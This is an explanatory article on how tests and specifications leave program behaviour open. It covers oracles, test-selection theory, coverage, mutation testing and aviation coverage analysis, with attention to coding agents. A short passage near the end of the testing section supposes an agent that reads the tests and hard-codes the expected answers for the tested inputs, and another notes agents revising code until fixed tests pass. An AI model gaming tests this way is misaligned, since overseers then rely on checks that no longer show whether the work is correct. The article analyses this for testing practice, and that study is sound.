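# Underspecification in tests and specifications: what passing checks leave open when the implementer is automated

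## What does it mean for a check to leave behaviour open?

A specification is a written statement, in prose or logic, of what a program must do. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result. A specification has finitely many requirements and a test suite has finitely many cases, while most programs accept more inputs than anyone could list. Programs that behave differently can therefore pass the same tests or meet the same specification. Programmers have always worked with incomplete checks, but the incompleteness matters more when a coding agent (a system built on a language model that writes, runs and repairs code) produces a program that nobody reads in full.

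### Two programs that pass the same test

Suppose someone orders a function that sorts people by age. The specification has two requirements: the output must contain exactly the people in the input, and nobody may come before a younger person. There is one test. Its input is Ana (41), Ben (29) and Caro (35), and it expects Ben, Caro, Ana. Both of these Python programs pass:

```
def program_a(people):
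    by_age = {}
    for p in people:
        by_age[p.age] = p
    return [by_age[age] for age in sorted(by_age)]

def program_b(people):
    return sorted(reversed(people), key=lambda p: p.age)
```

Program A stores each person under their age and then outputs the entries in ascending order of age. Program B reverses the list and then applies Python's built-in sort, which keeps people of equal age in the order it receives them.

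If Dev, who is 41 like Ana, replaces Caro, program A stores Ana under 41, overwrites that entry with Dev, and returns Ben, Dev. This violates the specification because Ana is missing, but the only test has no repeated ages, so it cannot detect the error. Program B returns Ben, Dev, Ana, with the two 41-year-olds in reverse order. No requirement covers ties, so this result is as acceptable as Ben, Ana, Dev.

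Program A's loss of Ana is *unchecked* behaviour. The specification rules it out, but no check covers it, so one more test would catch the error. The order of Ana and Dev is *underspecified* because the specification allows more than one result. No test can fairly reject program B until someone decides how to order ties.

Real sorting functions have the same gap. The Open Group's POSIX standard for Unix-like systems leaves the order of elements that compare as equal "unspecified". Sourceware's *Array Sort Function* (2024), a page of the GNU C library manual, warns that this order is unpredictable and that it can matter when the comparison uses only part of each element, such as age.

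For a long time, JavaScript's standard also left it to each implementation whether sorting kept ties in order. V8's *Stable Array.prototype.sort* reports that some engines kept them in order for short arrays but not for longer ones, which surprised developers who had seen ties stay in place in their tests. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, was one of these engines. Until Chrome 70, it used a method that could reorder ties only for arrays of more than 10 elements, according to Bynens's *Array.prototype.sort stability*; the Chakra engine's threshold was 512. A test with ten records therefore could not show whether ties would stay in order with eleven. The 2019 edition of the standard requires ties to keep their order, so an engine that treated them as program B does would now violate it. Exploring JS's *Array.prototype.sort()* mentions as one benefit that tests which depend on that order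 now work the same way in every engine.

### Intent, specification and test oracle

The *intent* is what the person who ordered the function wants, whether or not it is written down. If the list is a sign-up sheet, that person may well expect people of equal age to stay in sign-up order. If so, Program B meets the specification but not the intent. The person may also never have thought about ties, in which case they have no intent about ties for the program to violate.

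The *implementer* is the person, compiler, coding agent or training process that produces the program. A *check* is anything that accepts or rejects a program, such as a test, a review or a proof.

A test has two parts, an input and a *test oracle*, which judges whether the output is right. In the example, the oracle compares the output with the expected list. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that practitioners write test plans but do not often write specifications. Where the test suite is the only written record of what the program should do, program A violates the intent but nothing that anyone wrote down.

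The choice of oracle matters as much as the choice of input. Suppose the suite gains a second test with Ana, Ben and Dev as its input. Whether it catches program A, and whether it treats program B fairly, depends on how it judges the output:

| Oracle for the input Ana (41), Ben (29), Dev (41) | Program A returns Ben, Dev | Program B returns Ben, Dev, Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ages never decrease | accepts, wrongly | accepts |
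| Output equals Ben, Ana, Dev | rejects | rejects, wrongly |
| Ages never decrease, and the same people appear | rejects | accepts |

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) define terms for these errors in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*. An oracle is *sound* for a test if everything it accepts is correct on that test, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. The oracle that checks only ages is unsound. They expect oracles to be unsound normally, since an oracle often observes only some of a program's outputs and misses faults in the rest. The oracle that requires one exact order is incomplete, and a test built on it is an *over-strict test*, one that rejects programs the specification allows. Their example of an incomplete oracle has an expected value of 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, even though that is precise enough for the application.

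Terminology varies across this literature. Staats and colleagues use "specification" for a perfect, idealised notion of correctness from which the written document may depart, so their term is closer to intent. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reverses the meanings of "sound" and "complete", calling a specification sound if it rejects no valid program and complete if it rejects the invalid ones.

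### Acceptable programs as sets

A specification and a test suite each define a set of acceptable programs. A(S) is the set of programs that meet specification S, and A(T) is the set of programs that pass test suite T. Program B belongs to both sets, but Program A belongs only to A(T).

If no test is over-strict, every program that meets the specification also passes the suite, so A(S) lies inside A(T). We can count how much larger A(T) is in a smaller version of the example. Here the function can receive only lists of three different people drawn from Ana, Ben, Caro and Dev, in any order, which gives 24 inputs. It can return only lists of at most three of the four people, without repeats, which gives 41 outputs: one empty list, 4 lists of one person, 12 of two and 24 of three.

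The specification allows two outputs for each of the twelve inputs that contain both Ana and Dev, and exactly one for each of the other twelve, so 2¹², or 4,096, complete input–output tables meet it. The original test fixes the output for one input and leaves the other 23 free, so 41²³ tables pass it, more than 10³⁷.

More testing shrinks the excess, but even a suite that covered 23 of the 24 inputs with a perfect oracle would let through 41 times as many tables as the specification does, if the missing input were a list without a tie. Real functions have far more than 24 inputs. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a guide to the established knowledge of software engineering, defines testing as checking a finite set of cases chosen from a domain that is usually infinite. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) argue that far more programs pass the tests than meet the specification, because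 the tests sample only a small part of the input space.

The count measures how many tables the tests allow, not how likely an implementer is to write each one. Nearly all of those 10³⁷ tables are nonsense that no competent programmer would write by accident. One, for example, is right for the tested list and returns an empty list for every other input. The worth of a passing suite depends heavily on which programs an implementer is likely to produce, and the tests give no information about that.

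An over-strict test rejects programs that the specification allows, so A(S) is no longer contained in A(T). If the suite requires Ben, Ana, Dev, for example, program B is in A(S) but not in A(T). The same suite can be too loose in one place and too strict in another.

### The world outside the program

A program can meet its specification and still fail the person who ordered it, because what people want usually concerns the world, and a program controls only a small part of it. In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how requirements relate to specifications. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo.

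The customer has two requirements: nobody should enter without paying, and anyone who has paid should be allowed in. Payments and entries need not alternate, since a teacher may want to pay for a whole group of children first, so the first requirement is that entries never exceed payments. But the controlling computer cannot detect an entry. It can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. A specification in Jackson and Zave's sense may mention only events that the machine (here, the computer) shares with its surroundings, and may constrain only those it controls.

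Facts about the turnstile fill the gap. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, and the next visitor cannot push until the first has entered, so entries never exceed pushes. A locked barrier cannot move, so the machine can keep pushes from exceeding coins by locking in time. Together:

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The machine ensures the right-hand inequality. The left-hand one is a property of the turnstile, and no program can make it true. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, the requirement fails even though the program is still correct.

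Sion and April write the general relation in symbols. Let R be the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world and P the program. A correct development satisfies

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S

The specification together with the assumptions must imply the requirement, and the program must meet the specification. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler's course slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023), illustrate the role of the assumptions, W, with a traffic light. The specification is that crossing directions never show green at the same time, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The specification implies the requirement only with the added assumptions that drivers obey the lights and that cars work.

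Testing or proving P against S checks only the second half of the relation. Sion and April conclude that verification alone cannot show whether S and W were the right things to verify against. The sorting function also has a trivial W, the assumption that the ages in the records are right.

If W states only what is known, it may leave some cases out. Jackson and Zave knew how the turnstile behaves when unlock and lock signals alternate, but not what happens when the signals arrive out of turn (the mechanism might ignore them or break), so they deliberately made no claim about that case.

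### Ambiguity, contradiction and nondeterminism

People often use "underspecified" for three other conditions, which need different remedies.

A sentence is ambiguous when it has several readings. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might delete every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. The tie between Ana and Dev is different because that specification has one meaning, which allows two results. In Lahiri's example, the writer presumably meant one result and would call the other a bug. Each reading accepts a different set of programs, and the sentence gives no way to choose between them. Programs written to either reading would pass a test on the list 1, 2, 3. A test on Lahiri's list that expects 1, 3, 4 would rule out the first reading,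 so a well-chosen test can add information that the prose lacks.

A contradictory specification allows no acceptable program. Suppose the sorting specification gained two rules, that people of equal age appear alphabetically and that they keep their input order. If the input lists Dev before Ana and they are the same age, no output satisfies both rules. A test suite can easily miss this, because a program that follows either rule passes any test whose input already lists people of equal age alphabetically.

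Nondeterminism is a property of a single program. The newsletter Computer Things defines a nondeterministic algorithm as one with several possible outputs from the same starting conditions, and gives the example of a function that returns a random number plus one. Program B is deterministic because it always reverses ties, even though the specification leaves their order open.

Yodaiken (2016), in *the difference between unspecified undefined and non deterministic*, objects that programs are purely deterministic, and that researchers who call one nondeterministic generally mean that its behaviour or inputs are unspecified or undefined. This is fair if the random seed and thread timing count as inputs. But a tester who controls neither can still get different results from what looks like the same test, so one passing run is weak evidence that the next will pass.

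### Why an automated implementer raises the stakes

All of this holds whoever writes the program, but an automated implementer can change how much review the program gets before people use it. A colleague who reads program A will probably spot the overwritten entry even if no test catches it. Lahiri argues that this safeguard is weakening, because AI systems generate code faster than people can review it and some developers accept it with little or no review. Sion and April also argue that line-by-line review cannot keep pace with agents, and conclude that human control has to shift from the code to the evidence about it. Both papers assume this imbalance and do not measure it. Where it exists, acceptance depends on the checks, and any member of A(T) can go into use.

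Automated implementers also fill gaps differently. According to Lahiri, a human developer resolves an ambiguous request through knowledge of the field and conversation, whereas a language model relies on patterns in its training data, with no grounding in what the particular user meant. This slightly overstates the difference, since an agent can also ask. But an agent that does not ask still produces plausible code, and the code may not show that there was a choice.

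Often the same agent also writes the tests. Sion and April point out that code and tests based on the same misreading can agree and both be wrong. An agent that takes "remove duplicates" to mean "keep one copy" will write a test that expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and its program will pass. An agent that can run the tests and revise its program until they pass is also pushed towards whatever behaviour the tests accept.

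Automation can also supply more checks. Lahiri proposes having language models turn informal requests into formal specifications. Existing tools can then test programs against these specifications or prove that programs satisfy them. The difficulty then shifts to validating the specifications, and Lahiri accepts that the user is the only oracle for that.

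## Why can no finite set of tests settle what a program does?

Suppose a sign-up form uses a function that takes a person's age, stored in 8 bits as a whole number from 0 to 255, and returns yes or no. The specification allows people aged 18 or over to sign up. Each of the 256 inputs has two possible answers, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible functions. A test that expects yes for age 30 rules out half of them. Twenty tests at different ages fix twenty answers and leave the other 236 open, so 2²³⁶ functions, about 10⁷¹, pass all twenty.

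In general, if a function has D possible inputs and R possible outputs, and each of k distinct tests accepts exactly one output, the number of functions that pass is

Rᴰ⁻ᵏ

Twenty tests rule out all but about one in a million of the functions. For any untested age, such as 47, exactly half of the remaining functions return yes and half return no. Without some further assumption, the test results give no information about untested inputs.

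Testing all 256 ages is easy, but a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. If inputs can have any length, as text and lists can, infinitely many functions will pass any finite set of tests. Exhaustive testing also works only if the output depends on nothing but the input. A function that also reads the date could pass all 256 tests today and fail some of them tomorrow.

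Testers therefore have to choose, and SWEBOK warns that different ways of choosing tests can differ vastly in effectiveness.

### When a passing test set would prove a program correct

Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) gives conditions under which passing tests would prove that a program has no errors. The conditions apply to a *criterion*, a rule that determines which test sets are acceptable. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates them in logic. In words:

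- A criterion is *reliable* for a program if all the test sets it allows give the same verdict, so that the program passes all of them or fails all of them.
- A criterion is *valid* for a program if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one of the allowed test sets fails.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing any one test set it allows proves the program correct. If the program were wrong somewhere, validity means that at least one allowed test set would fail. Reliability means that all the others would then fail too, but the program has already passed one.

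Program A, the sorting function that loses people who share an age, shows how hard this result is to use. For each criterion below, a test may use any single list of the kind described.

| Kind of list | Reliable for program A? | Valid for program A? |
|---|---|---|
| Three people of different ages | yes, every such list passes | no, none reveals the error |
| Any three people | no, some lists pass and others fail | yes |
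| Three people, at least two of the same age | yes, every such list fails | yes |

Only the last criterion is both reliable and valid, and a tester would choose it only after thinking of repeated ages. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May report a further objection by Weyuker and Ostrand: for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that all the criterion's test sets miss. They therefore all pass, which makes the criterion reliable. Bougé interprets this kind of testing as a special form of proof. Running the tests is mechanical, but someone still has to prove that the criterion is good enough.

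Coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, does not provide that proof. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement, or even every path through a program, is not usually enough. Testing program A with the list of Ana, Ben and Caro runs every line without exposing the error.

### Why no general procedure can choose the tests

In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, Howden (1976) calls a test set "reliable" if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. Every program has a reliable test set, because one failing input is enough if the program is incorrect, and any set will do if it is correct. But Howden proved that no procedure can construct a reliable set for every program.

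We can write a program that takes a number n and runs another program, M, for n steps. It returns a wrong answer if M stops within those steps and the right answer otherwise, so it contains an error exactly when M eventually stops. If a procedure could always produce a finite, reliable test set, we could find out whether M ever stops by running the tests. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can find this out for every program, so no procedure can always produce such a test set.

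The same difficulty appears when the specification is an executable program. Testing then means proving, or finding probabilistic evidence, that the program under test is equivalent to the specification. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) identify this with the first of two notions of correctness that Budd and Angluin discussed in 1982. Budd and Angluin related both notions to the problem of deciding whether two programs are equivalent. No procedure can solve that problem for all pairs of programs.

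These results concern all programs at once, and testing can do much better on a restricted class. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) studied simple LISP programs that can only take a nested list apart and rejoin the pieces. If every element of the input is different, the output shows where each piece came from. If two of these programs do no redundant work and agree on one such input, they agree on every input. A single test can therefore settle what such a program does, but only because the tester already knows that the program belongs to this class.

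### Assumptions that make finitely many tests enough

Gaudel (1995), in *Testing can be formal, too*, makes such background knowledge an explicit part of the test. The starting point is the *exhaustive test set*, which contains every rule of the specification with every possible combination of values filled in. Passing it is equivalent to meeting the specification if the program's operations behave like mathematical functions, with no influence from hidden state, and if the specification can express every value the program can compute. The exhaustive set is usually infinite, so the tester adds assumptions about the program until a finite part of it is enough. Gaudel defines two common kinds:

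- A *uniformity hypothesis* divides the inputs into groups and assumes that a program that is right for one member of a group is right for all of them.
- A *regularity hypothesis* assumes that a program that is right for every input up to a certain size is right for larger inputs too.

For the age check, the natural groups are 0 to 17 and 18 to 255. If the uniformity hypothesis holds, one test at 10 and one at 40 are enough. But it is false for the second group if the programmer wrote "over 18" where the specification has "18 or over". Both tests then pass, and the function wrongly rejects people who are exactly 18. Regularity can also fail, as it did for Chrome's old sorting method, which reliably kept ties in order only up to ten elements.

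Gaudel concludes that nobody should present a test set without its assumptions. A tester who assumes almost nothing needs the exhaustive set, while one who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests. Useful testing lies in between, and weaker assumptions generally require more tests. In lecture slides, Gaudel (2017) adds that there is no sensible way to test a system that could be "any demonic system", though testers can check some assumptions by other means, such as static analysis.

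### What random tests can show

Random sampling avoids assumptions about how the program treats similar inputs, but it gives a weaker kind of conclusion. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its uses. If a tester draws N inputs independently from the same mix of uses, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

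(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

With N = 3,000, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 uses. A program that fails at that rate would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time.

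This is consistent with the counting argument. If twenty random ages all pass, the exact formula gives a failure rate below 14%, or at most about 35 wrong ages out of 256. Yet 2²³⁶ functions pass those same tests, and most of them are wrong at around 118 ages. A function chosen before the draw with that many errors would pass twenty random tests only about four times in a million. So a very bad function could logically pass the tests, but they would have been very likely to expose it.

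The bound leaves out a good deal:

- **Rare inputs.** If one use in a million triggers an error, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. A service with ten million uses a day would meet it about ten times a day. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. The bound also counts all failures equally, however much harm they do.
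- **Changes in use.** Suppose program A's customers are small clubs, and only one list in 10,000 has a repeated age. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 random lists include no repeated age at all. If a school then adopts the program, nearly every list will contain classmates of the same age, and the program will fail almost every time. The bound for clubs does not apply to schools.

The calculation is also valid only if the oracle recognises every failure and the program does not change. If an agent repairs the program and reruns the same 3,000 tests until they pass, the final pass no longer supports the bound, because the agent has fitted the program to those inputs. Supporting the bound again would require a new sample of tests.

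### Features that work alone and fail together

Teams often test each feature separately. Suppose a sign-up page can sort people by age and show only the first ten entries, and the organiser uses both to see the ten youngest people. If the program cuts the list to ten before sorting it, each feature passes its own test, but the page shows the first ten people who signed up, in order of age.

The number of ways to choose k of n features is n!/(k!(n − k)!). Twenty features therefore have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each feature can be on or off, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, settings. Adding a twenty-first feature requires one more single-feature test but creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples.

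One test can turn on several features, so 190 pairs do not require 190 tests. But each pair has four on-off settings and each triple has eight, and a test with every feature on covers only one setting of each. The order in which a user applies the features can also matter.

### Why testing works anyway

Programmers do not choose functions at random. If a tester could narrow the candidates to about a million, twenty well-chosen yes/no tests might be enough to single out one, since each could halve the list.

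The *competent programmer hypothesis* is one reason to think the list is short. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) quotes DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward as saying that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". Budd and colleagues make this precise: either the program P is correct, or some program in a set of programs close to P is. The tester then looks for tests that P passes and that separate P from every program in the set that behaves differently. If the tester finds such tests and the hypothesis holds, P is correct, because any correct program in the set gives the same outputs as P on all the tests and so must be equivalent to P. In the age check, "over 18" and "18 or over" are close, and a test at 18 separates them.

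The set of close programs is usually too large to check, so testers rely on a second hypothesis. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, and called this the *coupling effect*. Mutation testing depends on this effect. A tester makes small deliberate changes to a program, each producing a *mutant*, and sees whether any test fails. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) points out that mutants are worth targeting only if they are coupled to real faults.

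Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some programs written as decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the actions that follow. Distinguishing a table with n conditions and m rules from all its mutants takes at most 2nm tests. Under certain restrictions, the same tests also distinguish it from every other table with those conditions and actions. A table with 20 conditions and 30 rules would need at most 1,200 tests, although it has more than a million possible inputs.

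The proof fails without the restriction that no two rules lead to the same actions. Budd and colleagues give two tables, each with four yes/no conditions. The first table triggers an action when conditions one and three have the same answer, and the second when conditions two and four do. Eight tests distinguish the first table from all its mutants, yet the second table passes all eight and differs from the first on the other eight inputs.

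The evidence for ordinary software is mixed. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) uses Just and colleagues' classification of 357 real faults in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. Of these faults, 262 coupled to mutants, 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and 63 did not couple. The coupling effect is therefore a good rule of thumb, but with a sizeable minority of exceptions.

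"Close to correct" is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of closeness. Stein and colleagues tried to turn corrected Java files back into their buggy versions with chains of mutations. Even with an extended set of mutations, they fully succeeded with only 27 of 471 files. They extrapolate from partial successes that about 80% of the bugs would take 20 mutations or fewer, and see this as support for the hypothesis. They accept that the results would count against a strict reading of the hypothesis, in which one mutation should be enough.

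### Do these assumptions hold for an automated implementer?

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tested whether methods built around human mistakes also work on code written by language models. They had five models write 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks, using the original task descriptions and deliberately defective ones. They counted 73,785 programs as faulty because they behaved differently from a reference solution. They then dropped the faults that a quarter or more of the tests exposed and kept the hardest remaining fault for each model and task, which left 6,066.

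Language models also wrote the tests. From these, Hamidi and colleagues assembled suites with the highest available statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. For 32% to 39% of the faults on average, the suites included an input on which the faulty program and the reference solution gave different outputs. But the suites detected only about 1–2% of the faults, because the tests usually expected the wrong output. When the researchers had the model write the expected outputs from the task description, without seeing the faulty code, detection by the mutation-based suites rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

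The low trigger rates that Hamidi and colleagues report do not establish their conclusions that mutants do not couple with faults made by language models and that these models make different kinds of mistakes from people. They deliberately selected hard faults and did not filter human faults in the same way. Some of the "faults" may be acceptable answers to a defective task description, since the reference solution reflects only one reading of it. Most of the original faults were easy to find, and the median one showed up in about a third of the tests. The result about oracles is stronger, because the tests often reached the fault and still accepted the wrong answer.

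*Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) compares how people and three OpenAI models repaired incorrect solutions to competitive programming problems. The models tended to change more lines than people did, and sometimes wrote entirely new solutions. A tester reviewing such a repair therefore cannot assume that the new program differs only slightly from the old one. But the competent programmer hypothesis is about how close a program is to a correct one, and a large change from the old program does not show that the new one is far from correct.

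The theory also assumes that mistakes are independent of the tests. A person who writes "over 18" by accident does so for reasons unrelated to whether the tests include 18. An agent that can read the tests could write a program that returns the expected answer for each tested age and "no" for every other age. Uniformity would then fail outside the tested ages, and more mutants or higher coverage would not restore it.

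### Properties that cover every input

The counting argument does not apply to a property stated for all inputs, because one sentence can constrain all of them. An example is "if the function accepts an age, it accepts every higher age". Of the 2²⁵⁶ possible age checks, only 257 satisfy this property: one for each possible minimum age from 0 to 255, and one that rejects everyone. Among these, only the correct function returns no for 17 and yes for 18, so two tests are enough to identify it.

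Someone still has to show that the program has the property. Property-based testing checks it on many generated inputs, which are only a sample, whereas a proof can cover every input.

A property also constrains only what it covers. The function that rejects everyone satisfies the property above. The sorting function's two requirements cover only the returned list, so a program that sorts correctly and then deletes the original sign-up sheet satisfies both.

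## How does untested code differ from an underspecified specification?

Two questions sort any piece of a program's behaviour. Does the specification decide what the result must be? Does a check judge the result? Either answer can go with either, which gives four cases:

| | A check judges the result | No check judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| The specification decides it | *Decided and checked:* the order of Ana, Ben and Caro, whose ages all differ | *Decided but unchecked:* whether Ana and Dev, both 41, both stay in the list |
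| The specification leaves it open | *Undecided yet checked:* the order of Ana and Dev, once a test insists on Ben, Ana, Dev | *Undecided and unchecked:* the order of Ana and Dev under the original test |

The entries are pieces of behaviour, so one program can appear in several cells. Programs A and B both sort Ana, Ben and Caro correctly, and the original test confirms this, so that behaviour is decided and checked. Program A loses Ana when the list contains two 41-year-olds. The specification rules this out but no test checks for it, so the behaviour is decided but unchecked. Program B correctly keeps both 41-year-olds, but this is also unchecked. Sion and April describe such behaviour as "correct without evidence" and point out that a later change could break it without failing a test. Program B also reverses ties, which is undecided and unchecked.

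### Why the remedies differ

A tester can write a test for a decided but unchecked case without consulting anyone, because the specification gives the expected answer. It doesn't give one for the order of ties. A tester could run program B on a million lists, see that it reverses the order of people of equal age, and still not know whether it should. If the person who requested the function chooses sign-up order, the behaviour becomes decided but unchecked, and a tester can write a test for it. If any order is acceptable, the specification should say so, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

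A tester who mistakes an undecided case for an unchecked one needs an expected answer, and the easiest one to use is the program's current output. A test that expects Ben, Dev, Ana passes as soon as the tester writes it, so nobody notices that the tester has added a rule. If someone later replaces program B with Python's plain sort, which the specification allows, the test fails. Someone again has to decide whether to adopt the rule or loosen the test.

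Sion and April propose release documents that distinguish untested code from an underspecified specification. In their example, whether an administrator may read every user's documents is an "open question", which a person needs to answer. Simultaneous payment retries on several servers are "not verified" because the test environment does not model them, so checking them requires a better test environment.

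The grid records whether a result is checked, but the check itself may be wrong. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. A method is supposed to compare two pieces of text by their contents, but a faulty version returned false when given the same text, "abc", in two different Java types. A language model that was given the faulty code and asked for tests wrote one that expects false. The behaviour is decided and checked, but the test passes with the bug and would fail if the bug were fixed.

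### Code that runs while nobody looks at the result

Coverage can't be used to answer either of the grid's questions. It is measured without reference to the specification, and it includes code that ran even if no test checked the effect.

Niedermayr and colleagues named an extreme form of this in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016). A method is *pseudo-tested* if the tests run it but still pass when its body is deleted. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) looked for such methods in 21 open-source Java projects. Their tool emptied one method at a time, or made it return a fixed value such as 0 or true, and reran the tests. Of the 28,808 methods they analysed, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, with shares ranging from 1% to 46% across projects. This count excludes any method for which a test detects even one effect, so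 much of the behaviour of the other 91% can still be unchecked.

One test in Apache Commons Codec called a method that compares the encodings of two names and stored each result, but never checked it. When the researchers added the missing check, they found that the first pair of names in the test data was wrong. In Commons IO, a class is supposed to copy whatever it receives to two outputs, and the test compared the two outputs with each other. With the copying code deleted, both outputs were empty and therefore equal. Of the eight problems that the researchers picked out by hand, seven were in the oracle and one was in the choice of input.

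If all tests still pass after a method's body is removed, the tests don't check what the method does, but this doesn't show whether the specification defines what it should do. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 of these "pseudo-tested" methods with the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth testing further. Their reasons for leaving the others alone included that the code was generated, that it produced debugging messages, that the feature was rarely used, and that the method was too simple to need a test. There may be no rule for how a debugging message should be worded, and so nothing to test it against.

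One case from SAT4J, a solver for logic problems, could count as either untested code or an underspecified specification. Sixty-eight tests ran a method that makes the solver faster, and all of them passed without it because the answers stayed the same. If the specification requires only correct answers, a solver without the method meets it. The lead developer considered the gap serious and added a test that shows the method's benefit, so speed was evidently part of the intent.

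Schuler and Zeller introduced a stricter measure, *checked coverage*, that accounts for missing verdicts. As Vera-Pérez and colleagues describe it, a statement counts only if the tests run it and an oracle checks its effects. The Commons Codec test would add to ordinary coverage but not to checked coverage. After manual checks on seven projects, Schuler and Zeller concluded that their measure was more realistic than the usual one. Zhang and Mesbah's results are consistent with this. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), they found that a Java suite's effectiveness correlates strongly with its number of assertions (the statements that compare a result with an expected one).

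### Coverage as a guide and as a target

Test suites with more coverage might still find more faults, even if coverage does not measure checking directly. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They built 31,000 suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests and measured what share of mutants each suite detected. A larger suite tends to have more coverage and detect more mutants because it contains more tests, so they compared suites of equal size. Among these, the correlation between coverage and mutant detection was low to moderate, and it was no stronger for stricter kinds of coverage. They recommended using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, but not as a target.

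Six years later, Holmes rejected this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), written with Chen, Gopinath and others. They argue that developers do not aim for a particular number of tests, and that coverage and suite size rise together so closely that correlations cannot show which of them explains fault detection. For 231 real faults, they built suites by adding one test at a time, choosing each test because it raised coverage. On average, these suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size.

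In the same paper, Chen and colleagues cut suites that detected a fault down to smaller ones that still met the coverage goal, and the smaller suites were substantially less likely to detect it. Some of the discarded tests were unnecessary for coverage but needed to find the fault. So although increasing coverage is a good reason to add a test, meeting a coverage goal is a poor reason to stop adding them. This is close to the advice given in 2014, but the argument for it has changed.

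Post-release bug counts offer little support for a coverage target either. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and its number of post-release bugs. The comparison is rough, because a popular project is likely to attract more bug reports however good its tests are.

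When language models write tests, the value of coverage depends on the code the models see. Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a known bug and a corrected version. Some models ran in two modes, which made 13 settings. When the models saw the corrected code, settings with higher branch coverage tended to detect more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. That figure is based on only 13 points, and among test suites from a single model the correlation was typically below 0.2.

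When the models saw the buggy code, coverage and bug detection were only weakly related in every comparison. The test that expects false for "abc" suggests why, since it runs the faulty line but passes because its expected value is wrong. A coding agent testing a program it has just written is in the same situation, because nobody has yet established that the code is right.

### How aviation tells a missing test from a missing requirement

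Coverage measures the share of existing code that the tests run, so it cannot reveal missing code. Suppose the specification required the sorting function to report an error for anyone with no recorded age, and the programmer forgot to implement this. A coverage tool would have no line to mark as unexecuted, and coverage could still reach 100%.

Aviation engineers get more out of coverage by measuring it only after they have written tests from the requirements and confirmed that every requirement has tests. Measuring which code those tests ran is called *structural coverage analysis*. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains this procedure as part of DO-178B, then the main standard for getting airborne software approved in the United States. The successor standard, DO-178C, still requires the analysis for software at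 level A, the most critical level (*Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, 2015).

Because the tests already address every written requirement, code that none of them reaches needs an explanation. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four:

| Explanation | What the unexecuted code does | What the project does about it |
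|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Implements a written requirement | Adds a test |
| Missing requirement | Something essential that no requirement mentions | Writes the requirement, then tests it |
| Dead code | Nothing that the software needs | Removes it, or makes sure it cannot run by accident |
| Deactivated code | Something meant only for other configurations | Shows which configuration runs it, and keeps it from running by accident in this one |

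Behaviour goes unchecked when either its test or its requirement is missing, but without a requirement it is also undecided. Dead or deactivated code may need neither a test nor a requirement for the current system. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, advises removing dead code, while NASA accepts that a project may leave it in place untested.

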